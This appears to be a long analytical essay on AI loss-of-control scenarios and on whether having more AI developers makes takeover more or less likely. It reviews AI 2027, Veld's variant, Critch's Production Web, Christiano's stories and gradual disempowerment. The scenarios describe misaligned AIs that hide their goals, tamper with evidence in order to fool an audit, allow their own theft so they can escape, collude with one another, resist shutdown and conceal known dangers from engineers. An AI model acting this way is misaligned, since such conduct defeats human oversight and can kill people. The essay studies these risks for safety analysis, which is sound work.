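The committee's decision is the clearest example of how competitors' positions affect the outcome. If DeepCent had been two years behind, the committee would have lost its best argument for continuing. If another American company had had a comparable system, the committee could have switched to it or used it to examine Agent-4. OpenBrain is so far ahead that nobody outside the company can check its AI, but DeepCent is still close enough that the committee is afraid to stop. With a much longer lead, the story might well have ended better.

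The bargain between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 in the race ending is less important than it looks, because people have already lost control when the two systems come to terms in 2028. The bargain removes the last chance of playing one system off against the other and leaves one dominant system instead of two. DeepCent-2 could have exposed Agent-5, but the scenario assumes that it would gain more by sharing the spoils. This is plausible, since DeepCent-2 would also lose its freedom if people started looking closely at AI.

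### The story with three

Veld wrote his scenario during a research programme, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were closely involved in choosing the plot. In it, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind at the start of 2027. DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2, as in the one-leader version.

The companies are competing for customers and investors, so they release powerful agents to the public in May and June. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software in its medication dispensers. Neuro-2 removes a rarely used safety check to make the system faster, and four patients in intensive care die of overdoses. NeuroMorph's logs show that the model had identified the danger and didn't report it to the engineers. The company withdraws Neuro-2. Congress requires developers to hand over their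 models for national security testing and provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

NeuroMorph also raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4 to 9 percent. Elaris devotes 7 percent and OpenBrain 3 percent. NeuroMorph's research produces better tools for detecting deception, and Elaris uses them to train Elara-3, which turns out to be aligned. Veld gives some of the credit to an earlier model's honesty training. If a model is honest about itself, its developers can see when its successor starts to drift, so honesty tends to carry over from one generation to the next.

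Agent-4 appears at OpenBrain in September, as misaligned as before, but this time it expects OpenBrain to catch it and prepares to escape. China regularly tries to steal American models, and Agent-4, which helps run OpenBrain's security, lets the next attempt succeed. In *AI 2027*, American intelligence agencies worry that a rogue AI might escape to a foreign adversary, but this never happens.

DeepCent gives the stolen copy of Agent-4 to its own model, Deep-1, to study. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and the two secretly cooperate. They mix their copies throughout DeepCent's operations so that neither can easily operate without the other. Agent-4's research ideas make Deep-1 so much more capable that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

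In October someone leaks OpenBrain's safety memo. NeuroMorph and Elaris complete the merger they were already discussing and keep Elara-3 as their main model. The president orders the two leading systems to test each other. Elara-3 concludes that Agent-4 is working against its developers, but Agent-4 has tampered with the evidence and makes Elara-3 look suspicious as well, so human experts can't be certain. The White House decides that "more likely than not" is reason enough and shuts Agent-4 down. China freezes its copy too, but Agent-4 has already escaped.

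This is the point at which people lose control of Agent-4, and by the definition of Bengio and colleagues it is a real loss of control, since nobody can get it back. But most AI is still under human direction. In November the president sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to the enlarged Elaris, which puts 20 percent of its computing into alignment and control. (Veld's summary makes this 20 percent of the nation's AI computing, which would be more.)

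Agent-4 then publishes its own weights and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them keep up. The US government threatens sanctions against any government that runs Agent-4. It also offers access to Elara-3 to governments that let American inspectors into their data centres, and sets aside 15 percent of America's AI computing for this. More than a dozen governments, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4, and some put it in charge of weapons.

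Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 percent, and they expect it to fall as Elara-3 improves. In December Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones. The United States retaliates but, on Elara-3's advice, goes no further, and the two misaligned systems decide to negotiate. Deep-2 gets 50 percent of the universe beyond Earth, Agent-4 25 percent, and Elara-3 25 percent on behalf of the United States and its allies. Most governments know only about the arms-control treaty that accompanies the deal. Enforcing the treaty requires shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing for several months, until new chips are ready to run the AI that will police the treaty, once again called Consensus-1.

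The division gives the weaker side a surprisingly large share. If Elara-3 has a 90 percent chance of winning a war, it should accept a quarter of what is at stake only if its losses from the war would equal at least 65 percent of the total. Veld explains the division by saying that Elara-3 dislikes risk and cares about the deaths a war would cause, while its opponents care about neither. That might be enough to explain it, but it also means that an AI with good values is easier to extort.

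### What changed besides the number of companies

The two scenarios don't isolate the effect of having more developers, and Veld doesn't claim they do. He treats the closeness of the race and Agent-4's resistance to shutdown as his two main changes. He also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent, and gives AI persuasion a larger role.

Changing the number of leading companies and Agent-4's escape one at a time suggests what effect each has. If there were still one leader but Agent-4 escaped to China, OpenBrain would have to fall back on Agent-3 and then Safer-1, while DeepCent had help from a much stronger system. That looks worse than the slowdown ending and probably worse than Veld's. If there were three close companies but Agent-4 let OpenBrain shut it down, the Americans could carry on with Elara-3 almost at once, and China would get no help.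 That looks better than either ending. So most of the danger in Veld's story seems to come from the escape, and most of the recovery from having a second good company.

But the second company helps only because its AI is aligned, which Veld attributes partly to his being more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. Diagrams in the LessWrong copy of the scenario already label Elaris's model "mostly aligned" in April 2027 and all the others misaligned. The hospital deaths happen later, so public alarm can't be the original reason for Elaris's success. If alignment were as hard as Veld's colleagues think, Elara-3 might have been a third member of the conspiracy.

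The endings of *AI 2027* are another reason for caution. The number of developers is the same in both, but whether humans go extinct or have most of the universe depends on two committee members changing their votes. In Veld's scenario, which has more companies, humans have a quarter of the universe. Choices unrelated to the number of companies therefore change the outcome more than Veld's extra companies do.

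Veld's scenario also isn't strong evidence that every version ends with a jointly built AI enforcing a deal. He borrowed Consensus-1 from the earlier scenario after two other endings ran into problems, and he says he doesn't know whether this reflects reality or his own lack of imagination. He also thinks the treaty might easily have collapsed into a world war. He chose to have it hold mainly because that version was easier to work out.

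Kokotajlo's comments, published with the scenario, are friendly but doubtful. He finds the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in his group's tabletop exercises. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have started. He also concedes a flaw in the original slowdown ending, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to switch it off. This flaw is unrelated to the number of companies, but it implies that the one-leader story is more dangerous than originally written.

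### Veld's three effects of a close race

Veld also thinks that, in general, a close race between several companies has three main effects: each company is more afraid to slow down, powerful models reach the public sooner, and there is a wider variety of them.

He expects the first effect to make catastrophe more likely, because companies will spend less of their computing on safety. His own numbers don't reflect this, since the two trailing companies spend two to three times as large a share on safety as the leader. He says he gave this effect little weight because OpenBrain already spends only 3 percent in the original, so competition could hardly push it much lower. That is a reasonable way to write a variant of *AI 2027*, but the resulting story includes all the benefits of competition and almost none of its main harm.

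He thinks the second effect reduces the risk, because people who have seen what AI can do will demand more scrutiny. In the story, the hospital deaths and rising unemployment prepare the public and the government to act on the leaked memo. The scenario with one leader differs less on this point than it seems. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July, only a month or two after Veld's companies release their agents. The release leads to no fatal accident, but that is a choice of plot. A close race may well make such accidents more likely, though the difference between the two plots is mostly luck.

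Veld is unsure about the third effect. More companies make it more likely that someone builds an aligned system, and also more likely that someone builds a misaligned one. A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Let *p* be the chance that any one company's system is aligned, and suppose that the companies' results are independent. With three companies, the chance that all the systems are aligned is p³ and the chance of a mixture is 3p(1 − p). Let *w* be the chance that people keep control when there is a mixture. If they always keep control when every system is aligned and always lose it when none is, three companies are safer than one when

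p³ + 3p(1 − p)w > p

which simplifies to

w > (1 + p) / 3

If the chance of alignment, *p*, is 10 percent, three companies are safer than one only if people keep control in at least 37 percent of mixed cases. If *p* is 90 percent, the threshold is 63 percent. Extra companies are therefore easier to justify when alignment is hard, because a single company would probably fail anyway. Racing raises the threshold. If a lone company would have a 50 percent chance of alignment and competition cut each company's chance to 40 percent, people would have to keep control in more than about 61 percent of mixed cases, instead of 50 percent.

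Neither scenario estimates *w*, but Veld does list what it depends on. An aligned system can tell the truth about itself, so its account will withstand more checking than a liar's, and it can expect people to help it. In his story, that help gives Elara-3 the computing power it needs to overtake its opponents. A misaligned system can use whatever attacks are hardest to defend against, without asking anyone's permission. Agent-4 secretly helps criminals so that governments will need its help against crime, which Elara-3 would never do. Veld thinks his two misaligned systems would eventually have won if Elara-3 had taken longer to overtake them. The aligned side's victory thus depends on its having far more computing power, and the same mixture of systems could have led to a much worse outcome if that power had been spread more evenly.

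### How close the race turned out to be

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected at once to the single leader in *AI 2027*. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published in April 2025, he argued that it was "very wrong" to imagine one front-runner with everyone else three or more months behind. He wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together, and different enough from one another that it mattered which was ahead. *AI 2027* expected the gaps to widen once the advantage of access to the best models began to compound, but Harms thought that the flow of people and ideas would keep trailing companies close behind the leader.

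The *AI 2027* team has since moved towards his view of the starting point. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo, found that the race looked closer than they had predicted, with the top American companies zero to two months apart. In September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing each other towards superintelligence", according to *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. *AI 2040*, by the same group, proposes deliberately letting dozens of companies catch up.

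Veld's starting point therefore fits 2026 better than the original does, but it may not fit the year when AI companies automate their research. Kokotajlo told the senators that he sees about a 50 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2028, which leaves time for one company to fall behind or pull ahead.

A one-month lag would also matter more by then. With OpenBrain's multiplier between 25 and 50, a company one month behind is missing two to four years of ordinary algorithmic progress, unless some of it leaks. Elara-3 would be examining a system that far ahead of it. Veld's plot partly allows for this, since Agent-4 is clever enough to confuse the results. But at these speeds the difference between one leader and three may be smaller than a one-month lag suggests, and Elara-3 is useful mainly because people can trust it.

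### A purer case and a broader one

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story that focuses much more closely on a single laboratory. A company called Galvanic trains a system called Sable, which conceals its aims, escapes, and gathers money and human helpers. It later causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. Sable doesn't need a foreign ally or a bargain with an equal, but the plot requires it to get far enough ahead that no other AI can stop it. The book's main argument doesn't depend on such a lead, because Yudkowsky and Soares believe that anyone who built superintelligence with present methods would lose control of it. In their view, if there were three leading companies, any of them could cause the same disaster.

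The study *The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios vary in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and in whether a single dominant actor controls advanced development or many competing actors share it.

In "Plateau", progress is gradual and development is decentralised. In one of its two endings, which is mostly pleasant, investors lose enthusiasm and cheap, modest AI spreads everywhere. In the other, a company called FrontierAI makes a breakthrough in 2027 and rivals hire away its researchers. Four months later, an open-weight developer publishes an equally good model with built-in protections against misuse. By December, outsiders have removed the protections. Criminals use the altered models to attack businesses and local governments on a huge scale, and nobody can recall the weights.

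In "Big AI", a few companies come to dominate AI, with agents that are capable but imperfect and still need human oversight. In the worse ending, the companies become so powerful that governments can't challenge them.

Criminals direct the AI in one of these bad endings and executives direct it in the other, so neither is a loss of control in the strict sense. Moving along the axis mostly changes which people are dangerous. CFG separately warns that people could lose control of AI, and that market incentives and rivalry between countries make this more likely by encouraging shortcuts on safety. That danger comes from competition and could arise among a few large firms as easily as among many small ones.

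It is also unclear where "Big AI" belongs on the axis, since a few dominant firms are neither one actor nor many. CFG acknowledges that its axes are not precisely defined and that its placement of the scenarios is approximate. The industry of late 2026 would be just as hard to place.

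## Loss of control without a takeover by any one system

In Critch's Production Web, companies buy software that makes them more profitable, and together their purchases create an economy that people can no longer steer. Unlike in *AI 2027* and Veld's version of it, no AI system plots against the people who built it. The story has many competing developers, but the same thing might happen with only one, because most of the pressure to automate comes from competition among the companies that use AI, and those companies could all rent it from one supplier.

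### How the Production Web grows

In the main version of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the management software uses a newly published algorithm to analyse a client's cash flow, working methods and internal messages, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can direct their staff with almost no input from them, and competition pushes nearly every industry to adopt it.

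The automated businesses that trade with one another include builders, property companies, utilities, materials suppliers, and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they can operate without any input from other companies. One of them then produces a version of the software for engineering, which improves the version for management. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

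Regulators lose track of the companies partly because banks run by people are too slow for them, so the companies pay each other in digital currencies, which leave auditors without a useful paper trail. The courts can't do much because antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are getting a wealth of cheap goods. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time everyone understands the danger, the factories have strong defences. The companies then use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need, since the machines can run without them.

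In this story, people lose control when they can no longer do without the companies. That may happen years before anyone goes hungry, and no single event marks it. The weakest step in the argument is the earlier claim that companies that don't automate fall behind. Critch assumes that much of the economy can and will adopt the most efficient method, but big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers and voters may object to automation. These obstacles would slow the process, but whether they would stop it depends on what people did with the extra time.

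### The same ending whoever takes each step

Critch describes competition to produce more as a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it recovers from interruptions, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. The group still gets there even if different people take the lead.

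He illustrates the idea with variants of the Production Web story. In one, the software automates engineers first. One company later uses it to produce software that does managers' work, and the story continues as before. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on the companies' activities. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract automated companies. Their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. When people ask their governments to shut the network down, the governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

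If Critch is right, correcting or shutting down one company's AI may achieve little, because another company will take over its work. Changing the rules for everyone might be easier, just as it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one member out of it. He recommends both building AI systems that strongly prefer not to push people aside and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level. The variants illustrate his idea well, but they aren't evidence for it, since he wrote them all to end the same way.

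Critch's "flash war" is the equivalent story about states. Two countries each build an AI system that watches for attacks by the other and set it to retaliate automatically with everything it has. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but they have public orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack, so the result is the same. Better detectors would reduce the risk, but a false alarm is this dangerous only because each country answers threats with threats of its own. The story requires two hostile states, but the same developer could have supplied both with their AI systems.

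### Christiano's two-part story

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) also begins with AI spread widely through society. Part one starts from the fact that trial and error works only for goals someone can measure. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying different messages and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn this way to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the society he wants. As AI improves, society therefore gets much better at persuading Bob and only a little better at advising him.

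In every institution that judges AI by numbers, the AI comes to pursue the numbers instead of the goals behind them. Police forces eventually reduce complaints by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. Companies increase their profits by manipulating customers. For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to do this, and they have to leave the choice of measures to AI as well, which again pursues whatever can be measured.

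Part two is about AI systems that seek influence. During training, a huge number of behaviours are tried and the ones that score well are kept. A system that seeks influence will score well, because doing its job well helps it gain influence. If developers favour systems that seem honest, an influence-seeker has a reason to seem honest. Such systems behave usefully until society depends on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed at once. Christiano expects the failure to come during a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. It could also happen without bloodshed, if military leaders gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

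Competition matters more in part one. Christiano expects some states to slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. Without rivals, a state could slow down and keep its position. It would still have the measurement problem, because even a world government would have to judge AI by results it could measure.

Influence-seeking, by contrast, comes from training, so part two can begin with a single developer. Christiano says essentially the same problems would occur inside one laboratory if takeoff were fast enough. Competition could still make part two worse by giving people a reason to rely on systems they don't fully trust.

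### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) turns stories like these into a general argument. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people can vote and choose what to buy. These systems also need people to keep them running, which creates an incentive to look after people's interests. If AI can do the work instead, that incentive disappears, and votes and purchases may not be enough to protect those interests.

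Companies pay people because they need labour, and people's spending steers what companies produce. If AI takes over most jobs, and then investment decisions, people will account for a shrinking share of spending, and companies will have less reason to make what people want.

Culture has so far depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. AI could come to produce most of what people read and watch, and competition for attention could favour material that exploits their weaknesses. People would then choose from a culture they had little part in making, and that culture would shape what they wanted.

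States need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that gets most of its money from taxing AI companies has less to fear from a general strike, and one with automated police needn't worry that officers will refuse to fire on a crowd. States that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they often give little weight to what their citizens want. Elections might continue, but AI systems would draft the laws and carry them out.

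A loss in one of these areas makes the others harder to repair. People with little economic power find it harder to influence the law. AI companies have the money and a strong incentive to oppose regulation, and a culture made largely by AI might present the change as progress. People would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

*Against racing to AGI* calls this risk "gradual aligned AGI takeover" and lists it separately from takeover by misaligned AI. Each AI system could be doing what some person intends, but people would hand over power to AI systems because of competition and a failure to coordinate. Better alignment of individual systems might therefore not prevent it.

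### Whether owners and officials would lose their power

In his response, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson guesses that these risks are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He argues that people without wages could still own capital, and that AI advisers could invest it for them as skilfully as anyone else's. People would also own the AI systems that produced culture, and senior officials could change the goals of those used by the state. Davidson adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

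Kulveit replied that ownership matters only as far as the state is willing to enforce it. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them. People could likewise end up owning the economy only in name. Kulveit also expects an institution's AI to serve the institution, whoever is formally in charge.

One reader objected that kings didn't lose their power so quietly. The English beheaded Charles I and the French beheaded Louis XVI, and later kings gave up power knowing what could happen if they refused. If AI follows that pattern, some countries will see a violent takeover and others will surrender to avoid one, which is much closer to the traditional picture of AI takeover.

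The history of monarchy is therefore a poor model for a peaceful loss of power, but Kulveit's point about ownership doesn't depend on that history. Someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage. If AI did all the jobs, a person who lost their shares would have no income and couldn't threaten to strike.

Davidson's objection is harder to answer for leaders, who could presumably see what was happening and change their AI's instructions. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that they might accept it anyway. A leader might take a deal that offered a hundred years of wealth and power before the AI took over. Leaders who refused would have less power in the meantime, and so less ability to resist later.

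A different criticism, in Jedlička's (2026) *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that the theory includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that would hold the process back, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise and fight over AI, perhaps well before it is powerful enough to displace them, and thinks this conflict could slow, reverse or suddenly redirect the trend. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from present trends, but the opposition could still lose. In Christiano's story, popular movements for reform are poorly directed, and the states that slow down fall behind.

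Several papers from 2026 extend the theory. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage in which people compete with teams of people and AI assistants, probably before they face competition from AI working alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less faithfully, the economy could start to drift away from those values while people still have jobs.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process in government. Public deliberation comes to look inefficient, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they need to challenge those decisions, and eventually can't take back the power to make them.

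The theory of gradual disempowerment is still loosely specified. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone. The paper also warns that people might not notice the change until they had already given up authority.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI disrupted the food supply so badly that nobody could reliably feed a city. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more narrowly, requiring AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control.

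### If every firm's AI serves its shareholders

In 2021, Christiano had already made an objection much like Davidson's in the comments under Critch's post. He argued that even if each company's AI does what the shareholders want, competition will still lead the company to automate, trade with other automated companies and reinvest nearly everything it earns. But competition doesn't explain what the company eventually does with its wealth, and Christiano asked at what point such a company would use its resources against its own shareholders.

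Christiano concluded that the AI in Critch's companies must be misaligned in the ordinary sense. He argued that shareholders need to eat and breathe, so if food or oxygen ran short, their AI should work as hard to secure them as it does to secure electricity. An AI chief executive on the shareholders' side would also explain the danger to the board and welcome help avoiding an outcome no company wanted.

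Critch replied that the boards give up control themselves. At first, each AI chief executive meets regularly with its board, which corrects it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never agree to stop.

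Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree, and warns against rounding "very nearly aligned" up to "aligned". Suppose there is a 99.99 percent chance, independently for each decision, that the board would approve of it. The chance that it would approve of all of the first 10,000 is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. After a million decisions, the chance is practically zero. This matters if mistakes accumulate, but if the board can easily find and reverse them, a few bad decisions in 10,000 may do little harm.

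Christiano considered an AI that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants to be a central example of misalignment, not a nearly aligned system. If an AI behaves well only when someone has time to check, the alignment problem remains unsolved.

They also disagreed about how quickly companies that care about people would lose ground. Christiano thought it would happen very slowly. Suppose that everyone earns the same return on capital, the average owner saves a fraction *S* of their income, and one owner saves a smaller fraction *s*. When the economy has grown by a factor of *G*, that owner's share of it has changed by a factor of

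G^((s − S)/S)

In Christiano's example, the average owner saves 99 percent, a more generous one saves 95 percent, and the economy grows 10,000-fold. He said the generous owner's share would fall by about half, but by this formula it falls by only 31 percent, which makes his point stronger. An owner who saved just 50 percent would lose influence over the economy, keeping only 1 percent of their original share, but would still be about 105 times richer than at the start.

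But Critch's boards are worried about speed, and slow decisions reduce the return on capital. If human oversight cut an owner's return by a fifth and everyone saved the same proportion, the owner's share would fall to 16 percent of its original size by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If oversight halved the return, the share would fall to 1 percent. Christiano's conclusion therefore depends on oversight reducing returns very little, which he believes will be the case once alignment works well.

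Critch also imagined that the parts of each society most devoted to production would cooperate better than the societies themselves, because simple goals are easier to bargain over than complicated human values. Christiano asked for an example and objected that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese competitor would lose money, so competition should eliminate that kind of cooperation. Critch answered that two monopolies might charge each other less if both of them gained. Such deals are possible, and companies already make them, but they don't show that production-minded companies would cooperate better than people would.

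The researcher Carl Shulman argued in the discussion that a few governments could stop the process. The United States, its allies and China account for a large share of the world economy and an even larger share of its AI and computing industries. Honest AI advisers would warn these countries' leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was about to die. Shulman thought these governments were few enough to reach an agreement and powerful enough to enforce it. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that humans would go extinct this century through a race between two or more cultures to give up control of their technology, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a unipolar takeover.

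By the end, the two sides disagreed less than their language suggested. Critch agreed with another commenter that solving either alignment or coordination would make his story much less plausible. They still disagreed about how much time and effort it would take to keep AI systems faithful to people. One reader suggested that Christiano expects checking to become much harder as AI grows more capable, whereas Critch expects it to remain fairly easy but to take time that companies can't spare. Technical alignment research is the most direct remedy if Christiano is right, but if Critch is right, companies might give up control even though they know how to keep it.

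### How many developers these stories need

All of these stories involve many AI systems or many users. None of them strictly requires many developers.

| Story | Main source of pressure | Could it happen with one developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Production Web | Competition among companies that use AI | Yes, if the developer keeps supplying them |
| Flash war | Hostility between two states | Yes, if it supplies both or they copy its technology |
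| *What failure looks like*, part one | Reliance on measurable results, with rivalry discouraging states from slowing down | Yes |
| *What failure looks like*, part two | Training that rewards influence-seeking | Yes, even inside one laboratory |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that no longer need people | Yes, though competition would speed it up |

Critch thinks that factories that build more factories may be more likely under multipolar conditions, because competition favours whoever produces fastest. But he is sure that a single power could build them too.

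Having more developers would still make most of these scenarios more likely, because it would lower prices and give companies an alternative if one developer refused to serve them. Both effects are weaker with only a few developers.

### Thousands of firms and two suppliers

Thousands of companies could compete as in the Production Web while renting all their AI from two developers. The current market for the strongest models is fairly close to this. Even with so few suppliers, each company would still gain an advantage by letting its AI act without waiting for a person. Companies using the same model would also remain rivals, because each would give the model its own data and instructions and want it to win business from the others.

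Two suppliers, however, could slow everyone down, for example by stopping their models from signing large contracts without a person's approval. They might also notice a change across whole industries that no single client could see. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each deployment. Having only two base models would help with that, although thousands of companies would still be using them in thousands of different ways.

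A supplier can impose a rule only if its clients would rather obey than leave. Let *v* be the extra profit a client makes each year by using this supplier's model instead of the best model available without the rule. Let *c* be the yearly cost of following the rule. At equal prices, the client stays if

c < v

Suppose the supplier's model earns a client $10 million a year and the best unrestricted model would earn it $9 million. The client will accept a rule that costs $500,000 a year, but not one that costs $2 million. If two suppliers have equally good models and only one imposes the rule, *v* is zero and the client has no reason to accept any cost.

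If both suppliers impose the rule, the client's best alternative is a weaker model from someone else, perhaps an open-weight model three months behind. How strict the two suppliers can be then depends on their joint lead over everyone else. Two companies should find it easier to agree than fifty would, but antitrust law could hinder an agreement, as Critch noted in discussing why boards fail to bargain.

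Both *c* and *v* would probably rise as AI got faster. Clients would lose more by waiting an hour for a person's approval if competitors' AI could do a month's work in that hour. But a three-month lead would also be worth more, so clients would lose more by switching to a weaker model. If *c* rose faster than *v*, the suppliers would lose their ability to enforce human oversight just as oversight became most important.

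A government could help by imposing the same rule on every supplier and on companies that run open-weight models. Domestic companies would then have no unrestricted competitors at home, though they might have some abroad. In Critch's variant with the automated banks, foreign competition of this kind leads countries to loosen their rules one after another to keep up.

### Whether a sole supplier would stop the process

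A sole supplier with no close competitor could impose much stricter rules, because *v* would be large. It might also slow automation unintentionally, since monopolists usually charge more and sell less than competing companies would. This effect would be weaker if the supplier could charge each client a different price, because it could then charge less to companies that otherwise wouldn't buy.

A sole supplier would have the power to stop, but it is less clear that it would want to. Its revenue would grow as its clients automated, and it would have the same incentive to resist regulation that Kulveit and colleagues attribute to AI companies in general. Its government might also press it to continue if foreign rivals were developing their own AI.

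Even a supplier willing to act could act too late. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and that the AI systems would not want the change reversed and could prevent it. The supplier would therefore have to act before its clients depended on AI so heavily, when there would be less evidence of harm and the clients would still be enjoying the benefits.

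A single system could also bring about much the same result without competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) models an AI agent that has to protect people's welfare. The agent can do best by taking away people's power to overrule it, because a welfare-based goal barely penalizes the loss of that power. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions reach a similar end through many separate decisions rather than a single agent's strategy.

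*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) reduces the problem to one person and one AI adviser. The adviser can only talk, but it gains power as the person stops questioning its advice. Checking before release that no single answer could do much harm would not be enough, because the adviser's influence depends on the person's trust, and its answers change that trust after release.

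## Whether many AI systems would check one another

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world with several superintelligences because some of them might be on people's side. In the thought experiment from their draft, each new system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. People would therefore have a 10 percent chance of safety if a single system won, but with a large population of systems, about a tenth would be people's allies. The argument assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others' and that a tenth of the population is enough to protect people.

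### The chance of at least one ally

If developers build *n* systems independently and each has a chance *p* of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

But real systems have causes in common. Suppose that with probability *c* a single common cause decides the matter for every system at once. It might be a training method that all the developers use and that either works or doesn't. Otherwise each system's alignment is independent. The chance of at least one aligned system is then

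cp + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

In this simple model, *c* is also the correlation between any two systems' alignment. With *p* at 10 percent, the chances are:

| Correlation | 3 systems | 10 systems | 30 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 51% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 38% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 21% | 27% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of systems would raise the chance only to 28 percent.

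The argument is also weaker if *p* is very small. Yudkowsky and Soares think that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). If each system had a 1 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of ten independent systems was aligned would be slightly less than 10 percent.

### How many allies people need

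One aligned system among ten still has nine misaligned ones to deal with. For ten independent systems, each with a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance of having enough allies falls quickly as the number needed goes up:

| Allies needed out of ten | Chance of having them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.2% |

A single winner would have a 10 percent chance of being aligned, so ten systems are safer than one only if one or two aligned systems are enough to protect people. Adding more systems mostly makes the share that is aligned more predictable. With 100 independent systems, there is a 98 percent chance that at least five are aligned and a 0.2 percent chance that at least twenty are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that people might survive if a "critical mass" of systems were aligned, but they don't estimate how large it would have to be.

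Variety among AI systems helps people when a few allies can protect everyone, but correlation is better when people need most of the systems on their side. If they needed five allies out of ten, for example, perfectly correlated systems would give them a 10 percent chance, compared with 0.2 percent for independent ones.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, conjectures that people may need every AI system to be aligned, because a single system that stands to gain by seizing power could set off a conflict that draws in the rest. If each of ten systems independently had a 90 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten were aligned would be only 35 percent. Saklakov doesn't prove the conjecture, and it concerns whether peace is stable, not who would win a conflict. Most countries, for example, have some people who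 would gain by seizing power, but they usually fail because everyone else is stronger.

The number of allies needed probably depends on what they have to do. While people can still switch systems off, one honest system that exposes a plot might be enough. Once a misaligned system has escaped, its opponents need the strength to defeat it or bargain with it, as the aligned system in Veld's story did. A variety of systems is therefore most useful early on.

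### How rivals could protect people

Suppose a plot works only if every system keeps quiet, and each system has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it. The plot then has an 81 percent chance of staying secret with two systems and a 12 percent chance with twenty.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made a broader version of this argument in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that collusion becomes harder as the number of systems rises and as their abilities, knowledge and tasks become more varied. He was thinking mainly of "oracles", AI systems that answer questions, with some proposing answers and others looking for flaws. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he adds that this kind of interaction can suppress deception even if each system is imperfectly aligned.

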